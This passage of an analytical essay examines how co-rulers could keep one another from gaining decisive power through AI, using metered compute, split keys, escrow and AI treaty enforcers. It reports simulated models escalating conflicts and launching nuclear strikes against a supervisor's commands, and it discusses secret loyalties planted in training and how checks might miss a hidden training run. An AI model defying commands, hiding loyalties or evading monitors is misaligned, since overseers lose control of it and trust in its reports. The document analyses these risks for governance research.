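If AI agents had been doing most of the work, a mass resignation would have been a much weaker threat. The outcome might then have depended on who held the administrator's credentials on the Friday afternoon when the board dismissed Altman. The board could have kept the laboratory running without him if it held them, but Altman could have ignored the board if he did.

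### Why the next case could go differently

These cases are famous because they ended in an arrest, an expulsion or a public quarrel, so we can't tell from them how often a sudden gain in power leads to an attack. A minister who accepted a smaller job, or decided not to collect files on colleagues for fear of being found out, would leave little for historians to study. Even a complete list of purges would overstate the danger, because it would omit the ruling groups that noticed the problem and settled it.

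The older instruments also needed many people to cooperate. At least one marshal refused to arrest Beria before the plotters found officers who would. Police officials had to decide whether to defend their minister, and Chilean generals had to decide whether to leave with Leigh. Each decision was a chance to stop or slow the shift in power, and an AI workforce would remove most of those chances.

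Beria's colleagues had sixteen weeks to become frightened, sound one another out and recruit an army. Co-rulers who lost their access to AI overnight would not have that time. Preventive attacks might therefore be rarer than in the past, because the rulers losing power would learn of the shift too late to make one. Or rulers might attack much earlier, on weaker evidence than the Soviet leaders had, because they knew they would get no later warning.

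## Which arrangements could keep one ruler from pulling ahead?

Rulers who expect no warning before one of them pulls ahead would have to agree on safeguards while none of them is far ahead. A safeguard could limit how much stronger one ruler can become, slow the rise or make it easier to see. It could also make a fight more damaging, or give the others a reason to believe that ruler's promises. Some safeguards help with one of these aims but hinder another.

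### Metered shares of compute

The most direct safeguard is to divide the chips. Each co-ruler gets a fixed share and can exceed it only if the others agree. Meters at every data centre record how much work the chips do and for whom, so the others would learn within hours if someone tried to take more. This arrangement limits how far power can shift at once, because no ruler could go from half the chips to nine tenths overnight.

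Equal shares of compute would not keep the rulers equally strong if one of them had better software. Two of four equal rulers could also pool their chips without breaking any rule, and together they would have twice as much compute as either of the others.

Metering also requires the rulers to find all the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the AI Futures Project would have the United States and China do this. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would find many of the rest through sales records. The project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage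 with the hidden 1.5%.

Co-rulers have to search only one country for hidden compute, but one of them may run the customs service that keeps the import records. A software breakthrough could also make a small hidden stock dangerous much sooner. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one participant asked how a deal could stay stable if both governments knew of an algorithm so efficient that either could secretly run many superintelligent systems.

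Once the rulers have found the chips, they need to know how the chips are being used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify limits on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that could run checks without exposing private data.

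That separate site might, for example, rerun a random sample of a colleague's declared jobs and report only whether the results matched. Inspectors would learn less that could help them attack the colleague's data centre. Suppose one job in a hundred secretly belongs to a forbidden training run, and the site checks 50 jobs a day. It would have about a 97% chance of catching the run within a week but only about a 40% chance on the first day, so a ruler who needed only one day would probably avoid detection.

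Nobody can yet do this reliably. Perrigo describes a small group of engineers who were still working on the technology in August (*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, 2026). Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one to two years. David (in Somerville) wrote in December that the tools were not ready to deploy (*Recent work on AI workload verification*, 2026). He thinks a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He is not an expert and used AI heavily in his research, but his assessment fits the others. Co-rulers who wanted metering today would have to depend on guards, electricity readings and people who check the logs.

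Even perfect metering would not show what a model had learned. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with Cold War inspections. A treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles with identical first stages, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights give no comparable outward sign of what the model will do, and a secret loyalty planted in an authorised training run would not change the meter reading.

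### Joint custody of training runs and weights

Under joint custody, several people have to approve before anyone starts a training run or releases a model's weights. Engineers can encrypt the weights and split the key into four parts, any three of which unlock them. This slows a power shift and makes it visible, because a ruler has to ask the others before taking a step that one administrator could otherwise carry out in minutes.

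States already put comparable locks on nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that these locks restrain individuals but not the armed forces as a whole. They are therefore a weak precedent for a promise between states, but a much better one for co-rulers, who need protection from one another.

Choosing how many parts to require involves a trade-off. In this invented example, each of four key-holders is unreachable 5% of the time, and a dishonest ruler has a 20% chance of stealing or extorting each colleague's part.

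| Parts needed | Chance that the group can act when it wants to | Chance that one ruler can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four | over 99.9% | 49% |
| Three of four | 99% | 10% |
| Four of four | 81% | 0.8% |

Requiring all four parts gives the best protection against theft, but it lets any member demand concessions in return for agreeing. The rulers could set different thresholds for different acts, such as three approvals to start a training run and one to pause it for two days. The percentages are accurate only if the thefts are independent, and a single flaw in the locking software could give one ruler everything at once.

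A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so its operator might be able to copy them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that would make copying much harder. They would divide the system into isolated parts and use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. RAND thinks engineers could build such sites with proven technology. Their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would suit running a finished model better than research. RAND's main concern is attacks by foreign states, whereas a dishonest co-ruler might already employ the people who work at the site.

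Holding a key also doesn't protect a ruler from the other key-holders. If three of the four rulers can unlock the weights together, they can exclude the fourth. Even under a unanimity rule, they might remove a member who refuses to cooperate, as the Chilean junta did. The key-holders' approval wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty hidden in the training data either.

Joint custody would matter most if the rulers shared a single AGI project, as some people propose for countries or groups of countries. No ruler could then race ahead in a separate laboratory, but one who seized the project would gain everything at once, perhaps without damaging it. In the bargaining model, the power shift would be very large and the fraction a fight destroys very small. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and designing any central project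 to withstand a coup.

### Simultaneous access to new models

The rulers could also agree that they all get each new model at the same time, with the same permissions and enough chips to use it. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly advises AI projects to share their capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. Sharing access mainly makes power shifts smaller, because a better model no longer strengthens only one ruler.

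The team that trains a model has it before anyone else. For all the rulers to get access at the same time, they would need the unfinished versions that developers save during training, or a rule against using the model before its release. After the release, each ruler could run the model in a separate data centre and compare the file's fingerprint with the others', so that an administrator could not secretly give one of them a worse version.

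Equal access can still create a first-strike advantage. In the earlier example, patient rulers couldn't settle once striking first added more than 12.5 percentage points to a ruler's chance of winning. A new model that is good at breaking into networks might raise that advantage from 5 points to 15 for every ruler. Neither ruler would have gained on the other, but both would have reason to attack.

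A staggered release might help. For the first week, technicians could use the model only on supervised machines, to find and repair weaknesses in each ruler's network. The rulers would get unrestricted use after that. If the repairs brought the advantage of striking first back to 5 points, a deal would again be possible.

Sharing research closes a gap more permanently than sharing a finished model, because followers can build the next model themselves. The AI Futures Project wants governments to make all AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders.

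Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* identifies a danger in publishing AI research. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms and a joint body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Banned but well-known techniques would accumulate each year, and anyone who cheated could apply all of them almost at once. Publishing research would therefore keep co-rulers level while they obeyed the rules, but it could make a later power shift much faster.

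### Several independent suppliers

A ruler who corrupts the only AI supplier could gain control of every drone, guard and government office. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and prevent any one person from directing too many military systems. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the drones, corrupting one training run would give a ruler at most a quarter of them. The suppliers could also inspect one another's systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would have AI from other companies and countries monitor each company's AI.

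Control of a quarter of the drones would still be enough for one ruler to pull ahead if the other drones didn't intervene. Those drones would therefore need instructions to resist whoever broke the agreement, and a way to determine who that was.

Suppliers that look independent may share a weakness. All four might start from the same public model, use the same coding agents or rent chips in the same building. A ruler who corrupted what they shared would affect all four. Each supplier might also become attached to one ruler and serve, in effect, as that ruler's private army.

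Having more suppliers also means more organisations could break the rules. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 19% with four suppliers, up from 5% with one. But a rule-breaker among four would face three others with comparable AI, which a monopoly would not. Several suppliers therefore seem safer if the leading one can't gain a decisive advantage before the rest respond. If AI research could speed up enough to give one supplier that advantage within days, each additional supplier would add to the danger. Forethought raises this concern about Plan A, under which more and more companies and countries would acquire the means for a very fast intelligence explosion.

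### Making every ruler's compute vulnerable

Some arrangements try to remove the benefit of cheating rather than make it impossible. In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They move their chips into data centres that both can inspect, and jointly raise the permitted level of AI. To protect the agreement, they deliberately enter what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

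Forethought describes an arrangement in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. American chips would keep running only while China sent them encrypted "continue" messages, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. A country that caught the other cheating would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. The cheating country would therefore lose more by breaking the deal and find it harder to keep any advantage.

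The other side would have to notice and act very quickly. Under the plan, software progress pauses around 2030, but the world's stock of compute keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The cheating side might also disable the shutdown mechanism, smuggle out the weights or send troops to protect the buildings before the other side attacked.

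Forethought worries most that the victim would not carry out the threat to destroy the cheat's data centres. The cheat would respond by destroying the victim's data centres too, so fear of retaliation would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat, whereas in nuclear deterrence it restrains the attacker. The destruction might also have to include chip factories and robots, and so most of the physical economy.

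Punishing a cheater could leave the victim further behind. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If both lost their exposed data centres, they would fall back on reserves in protected storage. The United States would have 80% of those reserves and China 8%. China would go from a little over half of America's compute to a tenth of it, so it would have a strong reason not to punish American cheating.

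Suppose one of two co-rulers has cheated, and submitting would leave the second with 20% of the benefits. The second has threatened to destroy everyone's data centres, which would restore an even balance of power. Carrying out the threat is better for the second ruler than submitting only if it destroys less than 60% of the benefits, because at 60% an equal share of what remains would also be 20%. The threat therefore becomes less believable the more a state depends on AI.

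Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. A ruler who cheated could then no longer count on the victim hesitating. But even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year means about an 18% chance of at least one over 20 years.

### Would mutual vulnerability work for individuals?

Each co-ruler could give another the power to shut down their data centres. The other ruler's engineer could sit beside the main switch, and each chip could require a new code from that ruler every day. The switch would work much faster than an air strike and leave the chips intact.

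Codes that expire would be especially useful to an individual, because arresting the person who holds them would destroy more of the benefits. Suppose a purge would normally destroy 5% of the benefits, but the victim's codes then lapse and rebuilding uses up 30% of what is left. The total loss is then about 33.5%, just over the one-third at which two patient, evenly matched rulers can always find a deal.

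The captors could try to force the victim to keep sending codes. The victim could prepare a false code that shuts the chips down, although using it might be fatal. Codes could also lapse because their owner had a heart attack, so the rulers would need successors. A rival might bribe or threaten a successor. A rising ruler could collect unlocked chips beforehand, so the deterrent works only if nearly all useful compute requires the codes.

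A scheme with more than two parties must specify who can destroy whose compute. Forethought gives the example of Europe joining the scheme and placing some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then destroy all of Europe's compute alone, and China and Europe could cooperate against the United States.

Four co-rulers might agree that any two of them can shut down another's chips. A ruler who cheated would then need two allies to escape punishment, and a false accuser would need one ally to shut down an innocent ruler's chips. If any ruler could order a shutdown alone, punishment would be more certain, but each ruler could also blackmail the other three.

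Moving the compute sites abroad would avoid relying on guards whom one of the rulers might control. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign countries with their own interests. A small group that kept its compute abroad would also depend on the host country. Friedman also argues that vulnerability does not necessarily bring stability. Among co-rulers, the outcome depends on whether they can lose their compute without losing their lives or protection. If the same chips control a ruler's bodyguards, a colleague who can switch off the chips can also carry out a coup.

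### Can a ruler with a decisive lead promise restraint?

If one ruler pulls ahead anyway, the others have to decide whether to trust that person. Patell and Guest study this problem between states, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

Ordinary reassurance may fail for two reasons. First, a penalty that matters today may seem trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, a government's intentions may change, because new people take office or because the same people come to want dominance. Co-rulers would know one another well, but none would have seen how another behaves with absolute power.

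A ruler can reassure the others by accepting a cost. The table lists four kinds of cost from their paper, with examples adapted to co-rulers.

| Kind of cost | When the ruler pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Giving away a personal fortune | A ruler who plans a purge would pay too |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Paying colleagues a pension every year | The same |
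| Tied hands | Later, and only for breaking the promise | Swearing in public never to remove a colleague | Perhaps nobody could still impose the penalty |
| Reducible | Now, but the ruler recovers it by keeping the promise | Placing chips in a third party's custody | The amount may be too small, or the ruler may seize it back |

Patell and Guest explain why sunk costs fail to show that a state is trustworthy. An aggressive state gains more from avoiding an early attack than a restrained one does, so it would give up at least as much to look trustworthy. In the first example from the bargaining model, a rising ruler who intends to share equally forever expects 10 from peace and 8 from fighting now, so he would give up as much as 2 to prevent an attack. A ruler who plans to share equally today and fight after the shift can expect about 12.7, so he would give up as much as 4.7. A large gift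 therefore doesn't show that the giver intends to keep sharing equally.

Commitments work better when somebody can punish a ruler for breaking them. A democratic government might fear its voters or Congress, and Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more authority over the use of force. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Co-rulers who no longer depend on mass support have even less to fear from the public.

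Escrow is more promising. A third party holds something valuable until its owner has kept a promise. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a jurisdiction that the United States has little control over, and letting the United States use them remotely. The United States could benefit from the chips indefinitely, but if it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the chips stay with the host, the parties don't have to choose a date for returning the deposit, after which it would no longer secure the promise.

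The deposit must be worth more than the gain from betrayal. After the shift in the earlier example, the rising ruler expects 12.8 from fighting and 10 from continuing to share equally. A deposit worth more than 2.8, or 28% of that ruler's share, would make keeping the promise the better choice, provided that the ruler would be certain to lose the deposit by fighting, in addition to the usual damage from a fight. If the ruler instead had a 95% chance of winning and a fight would destroy only 5% of the benefits, the deposit would need to be worth about 80% of the share.

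A ruler strong enough to defeat the others might also be able to recover the deposit by force. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike the other rulers and the deposit at the same time. If the co-rulers are all in one capital, striking both targets might not be much harder than striking one.

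A stronger promise, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", would make betrayal impossible. Co-rulers could train all their AI systems to refuse to help one member remove another. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly recommends rules against helping with coups. A related idea is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Drones that could defend a ruler's residence but never leave its grounds would reduce the advantage of striking first.

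Patell and Guest give several reasons why guarantees of this kind are beyond present technology:

- Developers can't reliably make a model refuse certain requests, and someone with access to the weights can cheaply remove the refusals.
- The others would have to verify both that the known systems obey the rule and that no unknown system exists.
- An AI that refuses to design weapons might still help with research that leads to them.
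- The guarantee has to survive when one generation of AI helps to build the next, and a system designed to preserve its own rules would also be hard to correct if the rules turned out to be wrong.

The paper concludes that it is difficult to make a credible promise if everyone is certain that one state alone will gain overwhelming power, though many policy measures combined with technical breakthroughs might make it possible. Making a credible promise is easier when others are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether that state will get it, and whether it would use it to destroy them. If a co-ruler gives each of these a 70% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 34%. Moderate evidence of restraint might then be enough to prevent an attack. The co-ruler may also need to trust the ruler who is ahead for only a year or two, until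 another model restores the balance.

### Could AI enforce the agreement?

All these difficulties arise because nobody has authority over the strongest ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could itself enforce agreements. Co-rulers would jointly build a system like the treaty enforcer in *AI 2027* and give it control of the guards, the data centres or both. Plan A ends with a similar arrangement. According to Astral Codex Ten, around 2040 people would give AI systems they had come to trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders would still make policy, but the AI would refuse to help with a coup.

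An enforcer would do more than any other arrangement to make promises credible. In the earlier example, the declining ruler could get 8 by fighting, while an enforceable equal split was worth 10. Even an imperfect enforcer could be enough. If the declining ruler could still fight from the weaker position after the enforcer failed, that ruler would prefer the agreement when the enforcer had at least a 69% chance of working. If failure meant losing everything from the next period onwards, the enforcer would need about a 79% chance of working.

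One objection is that whoever trains, hosts or audits the enforcer might control it. The trainer could plant a secret loyalty. The host could switch it off, alter it or feed it false reports of an attack. An auditor could miss or conceal the problem. Help Net Security warns that a military AI might produce a flawless external record while its internal reasoning moved towards a pre-emptive strike.

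An enforcer could also misjudge a crisis even if nobody had corrupted it. Help Net Security describes a study in which five language models acted as national decision-makers in simulated conflicts, and all five tended to escalate. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Today's models are much more capable than either group, and simulations may not predict real behaviour, but these results are a reason to be cautious about automatic punishment.

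Joint training is one reply to the objection. Each ruler could send specialists, propose tests and reject suspicious data. If the training software gave identical results each time, every ruler could repeat the run on separate machines and compare fingerprints of the finished weights. This would reveal a secret change to one run, though the rulers would have to pay for several. The comparison would still miss a problem in data that everyone had approved, and the ruler with the best researchers would be best able to hide one there.

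Mutual inspection could protect the buildings and records. The enforcer might be easier to inspect than a ruler's whole AI programme, because it would need fewer abilities and its designers would have no commercial secrets. But if it guarded the rulers, inspectors would learn how that protection worked.

Each of four rulers could host a copy of the enforcer in their own data centre, and it would act only when at least three copies agreed. A ruler who tampered with one copy could then neither trigger a punishment nor prevent one. But all four copies would have the same weights, so a loyalty planted during training would be present in each. The copies would also need separate sources of information, or a single false report could mislead them all.

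The rulers could instead train one enforcer each and require three of the four to agree, so that no single training run would decide everything. But each enforcer might favour the ruler who trained it, and three rulers could then still combine against the fourth. Four enforcers trained by outsiders would be more independent, if the council could find outsiders that no member controlled.

Joint training, inspection and separate copies seem most useful together, because each guards against a different way of capturing the enforcer. They have to be in place before the power shift, so the rising ruler must give up real control while the others can still refuse a bad design. The handover should happen in small steps so that nobody gains by withdrawing halfway. Someone will later have to update the enforcer, since a ruler with a much newer model might outwit it, but each update would give the rulers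 another chance to capture it.

### What a stable council would mean for everyone else

An arrangement that protects co-rulers from one another may also protect them from the people they govern. If four rulers divide all the compute, nobody else has any. An enforcer that prevents coups might also act against a popular uprising or a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd, unless its designers had taught it to treat those cases differently from coups, and the rulers would have little reason to ask for that.

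Quarrels within a ruling group have sometimes given outsiders an opportunity, as when Chile's air force commander acknowledged Pinochet's defeat in 1988. Rulers who could no longer threaten or abandon one another might never split in this way.

An agreement between human rulers usually weakens as they age and die, but one enforced by AI might not. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that institutions run by advanced AI might pursue the same goals for an extremely long time. Patell and Guest warn that technology able to lock in respect for sovereignty could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

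To leave more room for change, the council could give courts or elected bodies part of the key, or make the agreement expire after ten years unless the public renewed it. Plan A would also make the resulting models available to everyone. These measures would give outsiders some power over the council, so co-rulers would probably accept them only while they still needed the public's cooperation.
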